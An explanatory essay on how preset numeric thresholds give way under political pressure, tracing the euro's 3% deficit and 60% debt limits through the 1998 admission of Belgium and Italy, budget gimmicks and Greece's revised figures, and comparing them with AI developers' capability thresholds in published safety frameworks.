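# How numeric thresholds give way under political pressure: the euro's fiscal limits and AI capability thresholds

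## What is a preset threshold, and how can it be set aside?

The euro is the shared currency of 21 of the European Union's 27 member countries. The Maastricht Treaty, which governments signed in 1992, set tests that a country had to pass before it could join. The threshold for government debt was 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. EU leaders chose the first members in May 1998 and included Belgium and Italy, although the European Monetary Institute (1998), the forerunner of the European Central Bank, had put their 1997 debt at 122.2% and 121.6% of GDP, respectively.

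Nobody repealed or raised the 60% figure to accommodate them. Statistics Netherlands, in *European standards for total public debt and general government balance*, still lists it among the rules for every euro country. So a limit can remain unchanged while the people who apply it approve a case at twice the figure. Whether they were entitled to do so is a separate question, because the treaty's sentence about debt also qualifies the number.

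The 60% figure is a preset threshold, meaning a number or defined condition, fixed in advance, that is supposed to change what decision-makers do when it is crossed. Bank supervisors, space agencies and the committees that monitor drug trials all use such thresholds, and companies that build the most capable AI systems have used them since 2023. They all set thresholds early for much the same reason, which is to choose them before knowing which case will cross them or how badly they will want to go ahead when one does.

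### The four parts of a threshold

To have any effect, a threshold needs four parts: a quantity with a level set for it, a method of measurement, a person or body that makes the determination (the formal decision on whether the quantity has crossed the level), and a consequence. For example, a town might ban garden watering when its reservoir is less than 40% full. The quantity is the water in the reservoir, and the level is 40%. A gauge at the dam measures the water. The water board reads the gauge and declares a shortage, and the consequence is the watering ban, with fines.

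The EU's limit on government deficits has the same four parts, but each is more elaborate. A deficit is the amount by which a government spends more than it takes in over a year. The treaty calls its fiscal numbers "reference values", and the Slovak Ministry of Finance's *Protocol on the EDP annexed to the Treaty establishing the European Community* sets them at 3% of GDP for the deficit, planned or actual, and 60% for debt. An EU regulation defines what is counted. The European Commission (2026) explains that debt means the gross debt of the whole of government at nominal value, after cancelling what public bodies owe one another. The Council, the body of national ministers, makes the determination by voting on a recommendation from the Commission, the EU's executive. The consequence is the excessive deficit procedure, a series of escalating steps. Article 104 in EUR-Lex's *Treaty establishing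 the European Community (Nice consolidated version)* (2002) sets them out: recommendations that stay private, then public ones, then a formal notice with a deadline, then penalties that range from extra disclosure to fines.

A deficit of 3.5% requires the Commission to write a report that considers "all other relevant factors", including the country's medium-term economic position. The Council then decides "after an overall assessment" whether the deficit is excessive. The recommendations and fines depend on this judgment, not simply on whether the deficit is above 3%.

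The treaty's wording also leaves room for judgment at an earlier stage. A deficit above 3% still passes if it has fallen substantially and continuously to a level close to 3%, or if the excess is "only exceptional and temporary" and the ratio stays close to 3%. A debt above 60% still passes if it is "sufficiently diminishing and approaching the reference value at a satisfactory pace". The treaty gives no figure for a satisfactory pace, and it does not require the debt to be anywhere near 60% yet. The National Bank of Belgium, in *The Maastricht convergence criteria*, calls the debt test the more flexible of the two, "with greater scope for discretion".

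### Five ways to set a threshold aside

People who want to go ahead can exploit any of the four parts, and they can set a threshold aside in five ways without repealing it. The examples all use the invented reservoir in a dry summer, with the gauge at 38%.

- *Change the measurement.* The level stays where it is and the reading moves. The water board starts to count the silty water below the outlet pipe, and 38% becomes 43%.
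- *Read the wording loosely.* Decision-makers give a word in the rule a meaning wide enough to let the case through. The board reasons that a reservoir "is" less than 40% full only once it has stayed there all season.
- *Invoke an exception.* The rule contains a way out, and they take it. The rule spares "events of civic importance", and the board finds that the summer's garden competition is one.
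- *Decline to enforce.* They accept that the quantity has crossed the level and leave out the consequence. The board declares a shortage, announces the ban and fines nobody.
- *Redefine the threshold.* They keep a rule of the same name and move the level or rewrite the condition. The town votes, with the gauge at 38%, that the ban will from now on start at 30%.

Some of these methods are much easier to spot than others. If the measurement is changed, the published reading never crosses the line, so a critic can object only by knowing how the gauge used to work. When a board declines to enforce the ban, anyone can see that the reading is 38%, the ban exists on paper, and the sprinklers are running. A redefinition can at least be dated, and the date is often more informative than the new number.

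None of the five is improper in itself. Gauges improve, and a level that somebody guessed at ten years ago may be wrong. The five can also overlap. A government that relies on the treaty's clause on falling debt is invoking an exception written into the text, but somebody has to decide what pace is "satisfactory", and a generous decision is a loose reading.

### The euro's entry tests

Article 109j of the Maastricht treaty, in CVCE's *Article from the Treaty on European Union relating to the convergence criteria* (2012), lists four tests for adopting the euro, called the convergence criteria. The criteria were meant to bring countries' economies close together before they shared a currency. A protocol (a legal annex) sets the margins and periods, and its current text is in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020). Two of the four limits depend on how other countries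 perform. The table's 1998 values come from the European Monetary Institute, and its 2026 values come from the European Central Bank's *ECB reports on progress towards euro adoption* (2026).

| Criterion | What a country must show | Limit in 1998 | Limit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | A one-year average no more than 1.5 percentage points above that of, at most, the three EU countries with the best price stability | 2.7% | 2.7% |
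| Public finances | No Council decision in force that the country has an excessive deficit | Reference values: deficit 3% of GDP, debt 60% | The same |
| Exchange rate | At least two years within the normal margins of the exchange-rate mechanism, without "severe tensions" or a devaluation | No single figure | No single figure |
| Long-term interest rates | A one-year average no more than 2 percentage points above that of the same three countries | 7.8% | 5.1% |

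The exchange-rate mechanism in the third row keeps national currencies near agreed central rates. The protocol does not define "severe tensions". The European Central Bank's *Convergence criteria* lists the signs the bank looks for, including volatility, gaps in short-term interest rates and the use of central-bank intervention to steady the currency.

The public-finance test in the second row is unlike the others. A country passes if, on the day of the examination, it is not subject to a Council decision that it has an excessive deficit, a term that in the treaty also covers debt. The 3% and 60% figures affect the result only through that decision, so in principle a country with any level of debt can pass. Romania's debt was 59.3% of GDP in 2025, less than half of Belgium's in 1997, but Romania fails the test in 2026 because its deficit was 7.9% and it is subject to a Council decision.

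Even the inflation condition, which looks like the most mechanical of the four, requires judgement, because the treaty leaves open which countries count as the "best performing". The Commission favours a "non-mechanical" reading and leaves out what it calls outliers, countries whose inflation is far below the euro-area average for reasons peculiar to them. In 2024 it left out Denmark, Finland and Belgium, partly because Danish and Belgian electricity contracts passed falling wholesale prices on to households unusually fast. The limit that year was 4.1%. With those three countries as the benchmark, it would have been 3.1%, based on the Commission's reported inflation rates. The reasons for leaving them out may well be good, and the higher limit let nobody in, since none of the countries examined in 2024 met all the conditions.

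### Who decides, and what changes after entry

For the first round, the treaty required the Commission and the European Monetary Institute to report on each country's progress. The ministers in the Council, acting on a recommendation from the Commission, then assessed which countries met the conditions, and the European Parliament gave an opinion. The heads of state or government made the final decision by qualified majority, a weighted vote that needs well over half. The European Commission's *Euro 1999*, dated 25 March 1998, recommended eleven countries, including Belgium and Italy.

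Under the treaty, the single currency would start on 1 January 1999 unless another date was set by the end of 1997, and the leaders had to confirm the list of members before 1 July 1998. An earlier start would have required a majority of EU countries to meet the conditions. The 1999 start had no such requirement, so the currency would begin that day however few countries met them.

Later applicants go through a similar process. The Commission and the European Central Bank report at least every two years, or when a country asks. The Commission makes a proposal, and the ministers decide on it after the leaders have discussed it and the countries already in the euro have made a recommendation. The central bank therefore helps assess applicants but has no vote on whether they join. Bulgaria, the newest member, joined through this process in January 2026.

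These tests apply only when a country joins the euro. After that, its budget is covered by the Stability and Growth Pact, which EU leaders agreed in Amsterdam in June 1997. They stated in their resolution, reproduced in CVCE's *Conclusions of the Amsterdam European Council* (2013), that the Pact "in no way changes the requirements for participation". The Pact has no test for inflation or interest rates. It keeps the 3% and 60% reference values in force through the excessive deficit procedure and adds a medium-term aim of a budget "close to balance or in surplus". A government whose deficit the Council finds excessive should correct it by the year after that finding, unless there are special circumstances.

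If the Council never votes on an applicant, the applicant stays out of the euro, but under the rules of 1997 a member with a deficit of 5% faced no consequences if the Council never voted. Each step, from the first recommendation to a fine, needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, excluding those of the country concerned, and the treaty provided only that the Council "may" impose fines. The leaders at Amsterdam tried to make enforcement stricter with a resolution that committed the Commission to write a report whenever a deficit went above 3%. But the resolution only "invited" the Council always to impose sanctions on a government that failed to act, so the ministers could still decline.

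### Thresholds for AI ability

AI developers also use preset thresholds, though mostly without numbers. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it must add stronger safeguards or halt. A safety framework is the developer's published policy that sets these thresholds and states what follows from crossing them. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The wording of OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is typical. A model reaches it when, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give "meaningful counterfactual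 assistance" to novices who want to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then withhold the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. California has since put part of this into law through Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework, describe their thresholds in it and comply with it.

Two statisticians with the same accounts and the same rulebook should arrive at about the same deficit as a percentage of GDP, whatever they think of the government. AI ability has no agreed unit, and neither does "meaningful assistance". Developers can count correct answers to biology questions, or compare novices with and without the model, but someone must still decide what result counts as "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body of AI developers, reviews the alternatives to capability thresholds. The computing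 power used to train a model is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to danger because better methods keep getting more ability out of less computing. Limits on the risk itself, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, would be the most direct, but nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably. Capability thresholds are the compromise, and the Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed one among the open questions. Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds for their "important flexibility", whereas xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores. Those scores are more precise but depend on the test, so a developer can move the threshold without changing its wording by picking a harder or easier test.

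## How did Belgium and Italy qualify for the euro in 1998?

Belgium and Italy qualified through the treaty's exception for government debt that is falling. Nobody had to argue about how much they owed, because debt, unlike AI ability, has an agreed unit. The Commission, the European Monetary Institute and Germany's central bank all used figures that put both countries' debts at about twice the 60% limit. But the exception set no minimum rate at which debt had to fall, and the ministers who had to judge whether it was falling fast enough were working towards a launch date that the treaty had already fixed.

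### Where 3% and 60% came from

The 3% limit is a decade older than the treaty. Guy Abeille, a budget official in the French finance ministry in 1981, later told the newspaper *Le Parisien* that he and a colleague thought it up "in less than an hour". Abeille recalls, as translated in CounterPunch's *How Europe’s Budget Straightjacket was Born* (2014), that the new president, François Mitterrand, wanted an easy rule that sounded like economics to use against ministers who asked for money. The officials chose GDP as the yardstick because everybody refers to it. They rejected 1% as impossible and thought 2% would also be a strain. They settled on 3%, which reminded Abeille of the Trinity, and did not expect the rule to outlast the year.

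This is one participant's memory, some thirty years later. ENSAE's *Economy Finance Breakfast with Guy Abeille* (2019) supports it, but that page is a notice from Abeille's old statistics school for his own talk. The story is also a better explanation of why French officials would propose 3% than of why other governments accepted it. *Why 60 and 3 Percent?* (Priewe 2020) traces the number from the French negotiators to the Germans, who agreed to it. Priewe adds that in 1988–89, in the committee that drew up the plan for a common currency, Karl Otto Pöhl, the president of the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank), had already talked of getting deficits below 3%. So the figure had some German support before the treaty talks.

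The 60% figure roughly matched the debt the negotiating countries already had. Buti and Gaspar (2021), in *Maastricht values*, calculate that the average debt of the twelve countries in the five years up to 1989 was almost exactly 60% of GDP. They add that the two limits have "no solid ground in either theory or empirical evidence", and that nobody claimed otherwise at the time. When they wrote this, Buti was a senior Commission official and Gaspar ran the fiscal department of the International Monetary Fund.

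The two numbers do fit together, though only at one rate of growth. The link is a formula for how a country's debt changes from one year to the next, with debt and deficit both measured as a share of GDP:

debt(t) = debt(t−1) / (1 + growth) + deficit

Growth here is nominal, so it includes inflation. When GDP grows, last year's debt becomes a smaller share of it, and this year's deficit adds to the debt. A debt of 60% of GDP falls to 57.1% after a year of 5% growth, and a deficit of 3% brings it back to 60.1%. A government that borrows 3% of GDP every year therefore keeps its debt at about 60% if the economy grows at 5%. Buti and Gaspar consider 5% a reasonable assumption for the time, based on real growth of 3% or more and inflation of just under 2%.

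Hans Tietmeyer, one of the German negotiators, remembered this as no more than a "rough connection", according to Priewe. Priewe thinks even that overstates the link. The sum works for a government that runs a 3% deficit every year, but the treaty made 3% a ceiling, and a government that normally ran a 3% deficit would exceed the ceiling in every recession.

### What is a satisfactory pace?

When governments negotiated the treaty, Belgium, Ireland and Italy had debts near or above 100% of GDP. An absolute limit of 60% would have kept all three out of the euro for many years. Buti and Gaspar give this as a political reason why the treaty made an exception for debts that are "sufficiently diminishing" and nearing the limit "at a satisfactory pace".

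The clause does not specify how large a fall in the debt ratio is sufficient, or whether to measure it over one year or several. It sets no date for reaching 60%, and does not specify whether a fall counts if it comes from selling state companies or from inflation. The EU did not add a required rate of reduction to the clause until 2011, thirteen years after it had chosen the first members.

Ministers had used the exception before 1998, but the precedents offered little guidance. Berndsen (1997), in *The EMU Debt Criterion*, found four cases of ministers accepting a debt above 60%: Ireland in 1994, 1995 and 1996, and Denmark in 1996. Ireland's debt had just risen by 4.5 points in a year when ministers accepted it in 1994, but they judged it over the whole period since 1987. Berndsen described the grounds for the decisions as vague and not publicly available.

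Berndsen, an economist at the Dutch central bank who was writing in a personal capacity, tried to turn the clause into a calculation that would treat every country alike. It has three requirements:

- The country must meet the other tests at the same time. Its deficit may not exceed 3%, and it may not shrink its debt by letting inflation run above the limit for inflation.
- "Sufficiently diminishing" means that the debt falls by at least half a percentage point of GDP in the year.
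- "Satisfactory pace" means that the country, if it kept its present deficit and growth, would reach 60% at least as soon as a country that started from the same debt with a deficit of 2.5% and growth of 5%.

The third requirement gives countries that start with more debt more time. A country at 75% has 23 years, one at 100% has 38, and one at 125% has 46. Berndsen admitted that any such choice is partly arbitrary. He picked the 2.5% and 5% because they made 60% reachable without high inflation and within about fifty years, which seemed a plausible maximum for the most indebted countries. The method matched the ministers' decisions in three of the four precedents. The exception was Ireland in 1994, which failed the method's test because its debt had risen.

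Even on this very lenient reading of the clause, Belgium and Italy failed on the forecasts for 1997. Berndsen calculated that Belgium would need to cut its deficit to 1.9% of GDP and Italy to 2.0%, and that both would need to hold them there. The actual deficits for 1997 were lower than forecast, at 2.1% for Belgium and 2.7% for Italy, which left Belgium close to the level it needed and Italy still some way above.

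### How long would Italy have needed?

Italy ended 1997 with a debt of 121.6% of GDP and a deficit of 2.7%. If it had kept that deficit and its economy had grown by 5% every year, its debt would have been 121.6 / 1.05 + 2.7, or 118.5%, at the end of 1998 and 115.6% a year later. The decline would have slowed from about three points a year, because growth lowers the ratio by less as the ratio shrinks, while the deficit adds the same 2.7 points each year. The debt would have been 96.5% after ten years and 81.2% after twenty. It would have reached 60% after about 61 years, in 2058.

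If a country's deficit (as a share of GDP) and growth rate stay constant, its debt as a share of GDP approaches deficit × (1 + growth) / growth and never falls below it. If that level is above 60%, the debt never falls to the 60% limit.

| Deficit every year | Growth every year | Level the debt settles towards | Years from 121.6% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 5.0% | 63.0% | Never |
| 2.7% | 4.5% | 62.7% | Never |
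| 2.7% | 5.0% | 56.7% | 61 |
| 2.5% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 46 |
| 2.0% | 5.0% | 42.0% | 30 |
| None | 5.0% | 0% | 14 |

The result is very sensitive to growth. If growth were half a percentage point lower, the debt would never fall to the 60% limit, rather than reaching it in 61 years. Buti and Gaspar point out that growth in the twelve original countries has recently been nearer 3%. At that rate, a constant deficit of 2.7% would leave the debt stuck at about 93%.

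The Bundesbank's *Opinion of the Central Bank Council concerning convergence in the European Union* (1998) calculated what budget would bring each country's debt down to 60% of GDP in ten years if growth was 4.5%. Italy would need a surplus of 2.2% of GDP every year, and Belgium one of 2.3%. But for 2000 Italy was planning a deficit of between 1.5% and 2%, and Belgium one of 1%. The Bundesbank accepted that the treaty set no time horizon, and it did not present ten years as a new requirement, but it refused to conclude that a country could put off the adjustment indefinitely. The clause could be read with a horizon as short as the Bundesbank's ten years or as long as Berndsen's 46, so it could support almost any verdict on a country that was making some progress.

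### The decision

At a summit in Madrid in December 1995, EU leaders confirmed that the euro would start in 1999 and agreed to choose its members early in 1998, using actual results for 1997. A year later in Dublin, they found that most countries were not ready and ruled out a start in 1997. So the leaders did enforce the criteria once, when they could still start the currency at a later date.

They also publicly promised to be strict. The Dublin summit declared that the criteria "must be strictly applied". Both chambers of the German parliament had resolved in 1992 that the criteria must be read "narrowly and strictly", and Germany's constitutional court cited their resolutions the next year.

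Other remarks suggested a looser approach to the limits. European Voice (1996), a newspaper on EU affairs, reported that a Commission discussion paper on budgets inside the future currency area called a separate limit on debt "superfluous", because a deficit kept permanently below 3% would bring debt well below 60% anyway. As the table shows, that depends on growth and on how far below 3% the deficit stays. According to the newspaper, this was welcome news in Belgium, which had no chance of reaching 60% before 2015. In 1997 Jungle World, a German weekly, reported Jean-Claude Juncker, whose government in Luxembourg then chaired the Council, as saying that the treaty set 3% but left enough room for interpretation.

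With membership depending on a single year's results, governments made sure that 1997 was a good year, some of them partly with one-off measures. Of the eleven countries that joined, only Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had been within the 3% limit in 1996. In 1997 all eleven were. The Bundesbank's opinion reproduces the European Monetary Institute's figures, all as a percentage of GDP:

| Country | Deficit 1993 | Deficit 1996 | Deficit 1997 | Debt 1996 | Debt 1997 |
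|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Belgium | 7.1 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 126.9 | 122.2 |
| Finland | 8.0 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 57.6 | 55.8 |
| France | 5.8 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 55.7 | 58.0 |
| Germany | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| Ireland | 2.7 | 0.4 | surplus of 0.9 | 72.7 | 66.3 |
| Italy | 9.5 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 124.0 | 121.6 |
| Luxembourg | surplus of 1.7 | surplus of 2.5 | surplus of 1.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
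| Netherlands | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 77.2 | 72.1 |
| Portugal | 6.1 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| Spain | 6.9 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 70.1 | 68.8 |

Eight of the eleven countries had debts above 60% of GDP, so a strict limit would have left only Finland, France and Luxembourg in the currency union. Read literally, the exception for "diminishing" debt covered Belgium and Italy better than Germany, whose debt was only just over the limit but still rising.

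The European Commission and the European Monetary Institute both presented their reports on 25 March 1998. In its *Report on progress towards convergence and recommendation* (1998), the Commission proposed the eleven members and asked the Council to cancel nine existing decisions that a country had an excessive deficit. Two of those decisions applied to Belgium and Italy, which would have failed the public-finance test if the decisions had stayed in force.

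The Bundesbank adopted its opinion a day later, on 26 March, at the German chancellor's request. It complained that the debate had often neglected the debt criterion, although debt was a much better guide than the deficit to future conflict between governments and the central bank. A government with large debts benefits greatly from low interest rates and may press the central bank to provide them. The Bundesbank found that Belgium and Italy had made considerable progress, but not enough to dispel "substantial doubts" about their finances, and it wanted further firm commitments from them. But it did not advise the government to keep either country out. It judged a start in 1999 "justifiable", with "serious concern" over those two, and added that the choice of members "remains a political decision".

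On 1 May, the finance ministers cancelled the nine excessive-deficit decisions and recommended the eleven countries for the euro. The European Parliament gave its opinion on 2 May, and the leaders confirmed the list on 3 May. Seven of the eleven, including Germany and France, were officially in excessive deficit until that week.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 May 1998* (1998) assesses the countries one by one. It gives each country's inflation and interest rates and compares them with the limits, but it gives no figures for public finances. On that criterion, it states only that Belgium "is not the subject of a Council decision" on an excessive deficit, and it states the same for Italy. It does not mention the debt ratios of 122.2% and 121.6% or explain why the pace of debt reduction was satisfactory.

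### The two-year exchange-rate test

Italy and Finland also needed a generous reading of a second criterion, which required two years within the normal margins of the exchange-rate mechanism. The examination covered March 1996 to February 1998, but Finland joined the mechanism on 14 October 1996 and Italy rejoined on 25 November. By the end of the period, Finland had been in it for about sixteen months and Italy for about fifteen.

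Politicians had long expected the exchange-rate rule to be applied flexibly. In August 1993, governments had already widened the margins from 2.25% to 15% on either side of the central rate. European Voice (1995) reported at the end of that year that the countries outside the mechanism were in no hurry to join because they understood that the rule would be flexible. Göran Persson, Sweden's finance minister, argued that the treaty was really about currency stability and did not necessarily require membership. A senior EU official disagreed, saying, "They have to be in."

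In 1998 the Council accepted something close to Persson's argument, though not for Sweden. It found that Italy fulfilled three criteria and that the lira, which had rejoined the exchange-rate mechanism only in November 1996, had "displayed sufficient stability in the last two years". It used the same words for the Finnish markka. The treaty requires two years of membership, but the Council also counted the months of stability before membership. Sweden met the same three criteria as Italy, with a deficit of 0.8% of GDP and a debt of 76.6%, but the Council turned it down because its currency had never been in the mechanism and its central-bank law did not meet the treaty's requirements. The leniency towards Italy and Finland was fairly mild, since both would have completed their two years before the euro started.

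### How good was the case for letting them in?

On debt, the treaty supported those who defended the decision. The treaty that every country ratified included an exception to the 60% limit, which negotiators had written with countries like Belgium and Italy in mind. Rejecting either country just because its debt was above 60% would have been a misreading of the treaty. Debt also responds slowly to policy. The Bundesbank calculated that each country would have needed annual surpluses of more than 8% of GDP to bring its debt down to 60% in five years. European Voice reported that Alfons Verplaetse, the head of Belgium's central bank, called the debt "a reminder of what went wrong in the past" and argued that it was a poor indicator of present policy.

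Fiscal policy had improved. According to the European Commission, the average deficit in the EU fell from 6.1% of GDP in 1993 to 2.4% in 1997, and Italy's fell by almost seven percentage points. Belgium and Italy were both comfortably within the limits for inflation and interest rates.

Part of that improvement came from the prospect of joining. Investors who expected Italy to adopt the euro lent to it at lower rates, and its long-term interest rate fell from 12.2% in 1995 to 6.9% in 1997. Because the government had so much debt, lower rates cut its deficit considerably. The Bundesbank noted that this effect had made it easier for some countries to meet the tests for interest rates and deficits, and that some could not have met them without it. The figures are therefore weaker evidence of fiscal discipline. The effect also made it riskier to refuse Italy entry, because investors could have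 responded by raising its rates again.

Belgium had a better claim than Italy. Its debt had fallen by 13 points in four years, including 4.7 points in 1997 alone. At its 1997 deficit and 5% growth, its debt would have reached 60% in about 33 years, well inside Berndsen's allowance. Italy's debt had fallen by only 3.3 points since its peak in 1994, and its deficit had been within the limit for a single year. It is hard to find a reading of "satisfactory pace" that Italy met in 1998 but that would have ruled out any country anyone wanted to exclude.

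The fixed date made it harder to wait for better evidence. It probably did some good beforehand, since a government that wanted to be in the first group knew which year's deficit had to come down. It also pushed countries to prepare in other ways. Finland's finance minister said after the Madrid summit that confirmation of the 1999 start would make his government consider joining the exchange-rate mechanism. But in May 1998 the leaders could no longer delay the launch to give Italy another year. They had to admit it or start without it, and there were strong reasons to admit it. Many French and German companies wanted Italy in the euro so that it could not undercut them by devaluing the lira. For Belgium, there was pressure to bring in all three Benelux countries.

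A country left out at the start could still join later. The Commission told Greece and Sweden that it would review their progress in two years, or sooner if they asked. Italy could have waited on the same terms and been judged on two more years of budgets.

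## How were budget figures made to fit the limits?

In the 1997 accounts, which decided who could join the euro, France reported a deficit of exactly 3.0% of GDP and Italy one of 2.7%. Both would have exceeded the 3% limit without measures that improved the year's figures but not the government's finances. In 1998, ministers could therefore accept the deficits as reported, though they had to interpret the debt clause generously.

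### Lowering a deficit without saving money

The deficit covers a single year and leaves out much of what a government owns and owes. Suppose a state-owned company pays the government €1 billion, and in return the government takes over pensions that will cost it €1 billion. The government is no better off, but the payment counts as revenue now, while the pensions count as spending only when they are paid. This year's deficit therefore shrinks by €1 billion, and later deficits grow.

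*Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe* (Koen and van den Noord, 2004) catalogues measures that governments used to improve their budget figures. It was written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It distinguishes two practices, which governments often combine. A one-off measure, such as selling an office building, improves the budget balance for a year or so. Creative accounting treats a transaction in an unorthodox way that improves the reported deficit or debt but does little or nothing for the government's net worth (what it owns minus what it owes). Neither practice necessarily breaks a rule, and a government may have good reasons to sell a building besides improving its budget figures.

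### Three plans for the test year

As France prepared to sell part of France Télécom, the state telephone company, it took over some of the company's pension obligations in return for a lump sum of 0.5% of GDP. In November 1996 Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, ruled that such a payment counted as revenue. Without that revenue, France's deficit would have been 3.5% of GDP.

Eurostat consults a committee of national statisticians and central bankers on such questions, and many of its members objected to this ruling. Koen and van den Noord quote one account of the discussions about meeting the convergence criteria: "we were discussing a trick and we all knew it". Eurostat ruled the same way in 2003, again over objections. That year Belgium received 1.9% of GDP for taking over the pensions of its own telephone company, Belgacom, and reported a surplus of 0.2% instead of a deficit of 1.7%.

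Italy levied a "euro tax" in 1997, worth 0.6% of GDP, which it was to refund later. The tax worked partly like a loan from taxpayers, but it counted as revenue. Koen and van den Noord's list of Eurostat rulings from the period includes none on this tax. Koen and van den Noord also found several smaller Italian measures for 1997, including a reclassification of railway debt and a payment by the firms that collected taxes. Together with the euro tax, these measures came to 1.4% of GDP, so Italy's deficit would have been 4.1% without them. That is still far below the 6.7% of 1996, but it would have been hard to describe as close to 3%.

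In early 1997 the German finance ministry proposed raising the book value of the Bundesbank's gold, which was below the market price, and using the resulting profit to cover a budget shortfall. The plan contradicted a Eurostat ruling of 3 February 1997, and the Bundesbank objected vigorously. The ministry had to drop the plan, so the revaluation did not reduce Germany's reported deficit of 2.7%.

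In the mid-1990s Belgium improved its debt figure by using profits from central-bank gold sales to pay off foreign-currency debt worth 2.7% of GDP. This contributed to the fall in debt that ministers later had to judge "satisfactory". The gold sales reduced Belgium's assets as well as its debt.

### Greece's figures for 1999

Greece was not among the first eleven members. In December 1999 the Council cancelled its decision that Greece had an excessive deficit, and in March 2000 Greece asked for a new examination. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 19 June 2000* (2000) admitted it from January 2001. The decision gives Greek inflation as 2.0%, against a limit of 2.4%, and compares interest rates in the same way. It gives no numbers for public finances, as in the Belgian and Italian cases, and notes only that no excessive-deficit decision was in force. The budget data came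 from the Greek authorities, who had reported a 1999 deficit of 1.6% of GDP.

Eurostat doubted Greek data long before 2004 and several times published footnotes expressing reservations. In 2002 it made Greece count some bonds as debt and some payments to state companies as spending. Greece's reported debt rose from 99.7% of GDP in March of that year to 107% in November. A new Greek government took office in spring 2004 and ordered an audit of the public finances. It had an interest in finding fault with its predecessor, but Eurostat had been disputing the main items for years.

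The table compares the deficits Greece first reported, taken from Koen and van den Noord, with the later figures in Eurostat's *Revision of the Greek Government Deficit and Debt Figures* (2004). All figures are percentages of GDP.

| Year | First report | Before the 2004 revisions | After the 2004 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 1998 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1999 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
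| 2000 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | surplus of 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Two items account for most of the revision to the 1999 deficit. Greece had left out military purchases worth 0.86% of GDP. It had also recorded payments to state-owned companies, worth 0.73% of GDP, as purchases of shares, which do not add to the deficit. Either correction alone would have left the deficit below 3%, but together they pushed it over. Eurostat thought the new accounting standard introduced in 2000 made little difference to how the payments should be recorded, because EU grants for specific projects had financed most of them, and such payments belonged in the deficit under the old standard too.

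Greece's deficit had therefore been above 3% in the year before its admission. That would not automatically have kept Greece out, since a fall from 6.6% to 3.4% in two years arguably qualifies for the treaty's exception for falling deficits. The Council's earlier cancellation of the excessive-deficit decision, in December 1999, is harder to defend, because the true deficit for 1998, the last complete year, was 4.3%. With accurate figures, ministers would at least have had to argue for an exception, but the figure they were given was comfortably under the limit.

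Greece was already in the euro when its budget figures were corrected, and the treaty offered no way to reverse its admission. DW's *Greece Admits Breaking Rules* (2004) reported that a Commission spokesman saw "no possibility" of removing the country.

### The part of debt that deficits leave out

A government that hides spending usually still has to borrow for it, and the borrowing appears in its debt. Economists therefore look at the stock-flow adjustment, the part of a change in debt that the deficit does not account for:

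stock-flow adjustment = change in debt − deficit

The government of a country with a GDP of €100 billion might report a deficit of €2.5 billion, or 2.5% of GDP. It also borrows €1.5 billion for the state railway and records the money as a purchase of railway shares. Debt rises by €4 billion, so the stock-flow adjustment is €1.5 billion. If the railway uses the money to build a profitable line, the government has bought something of value and the accounts are right. If the railway loses €1.5 billion every year and uses the money to pay its staff, the payment is really a subsidy and the true deficit is 4% of GDP.

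A stock-flow adjustment is therefore a reason to look more closely, but many have innocent causes. Exchange rates change the value of foreign debt, and cash can arrive in a different year from the sale that earned it. Finland's debt in 2003 was 64 points of GDP higher than its past deficits implied, largely because it had used its surpluses to buy assets rather than pay off debt. Tricks such as the France Télécom payment and the euro tax would not appear in the measure, because they brought in real money that reduced the deficit and the need to borrow by the same amount.

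### How common was it?

Three studies tested whether governments used such devices more when they risked breaching the limits. Koen and van den Noord searched public sources for measures worth at least 0.1% of GDP in the fifteen countries then in the EU, from 1993 to 2003. They found at least one in 71 of 165 country-years. They then added the measures' value back to each reported deficit to get what they call the "bare" deficit. Governments had used such measures in 60% of cases where the bare deficit was above 3% of GDP, compared with 32% where it was below.

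Some of that difference comes from the method. Adding a gimmick back makes the bare deficit larger, so cases with gimmicks will land above 3% more often, as Koen and van den Noord acknowledge. They got around this partly by comparing countries according to how much control the finance minister had over the budget. Italy, where control was weakest, used gimmicks in all seven years when its bare deficit was above 3%, while Britain, where control was strongest, used them in none of its five. For a given bare deficit, gimmicks were no more likely after 1999, when the Stability and Growth Pact applied, than before.

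The second study used stock-flow adjustments, which do not depend on anybody having noticed a trick. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, took the same fifteen countries from 1980 to 2003. They reasoned that if stock-flow adjustments have nothing to do with deficits, an extra point of adjustment should add one point to debt on average. If governments use them to replace deficits, it should add less, because the recorded deficit falls at the same time. In symbols, with cov for how far two quantities move together and var for how much one varies:

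effect on debt = 1 + cov(deficit, adjustment) / var(adjustment)

Before 1998, they estimated the effect at 0.91, close to one. From 1998, when they consider the Pact to have begun influencing budgets, it was 0.25 lower. The simple correlation between deficits and adjustments went from −0.03 to −0.53. The result held when they excluded Greece, or Germany and France, or the countries that had bought assets with their surpluses. When they looked only at years with a deficit, the effect fell by a further 0.62 where debt was set to rise by more than 3% of GDP and showed no clear change elsewhere, as would be expected if the 3% limit was the cause.

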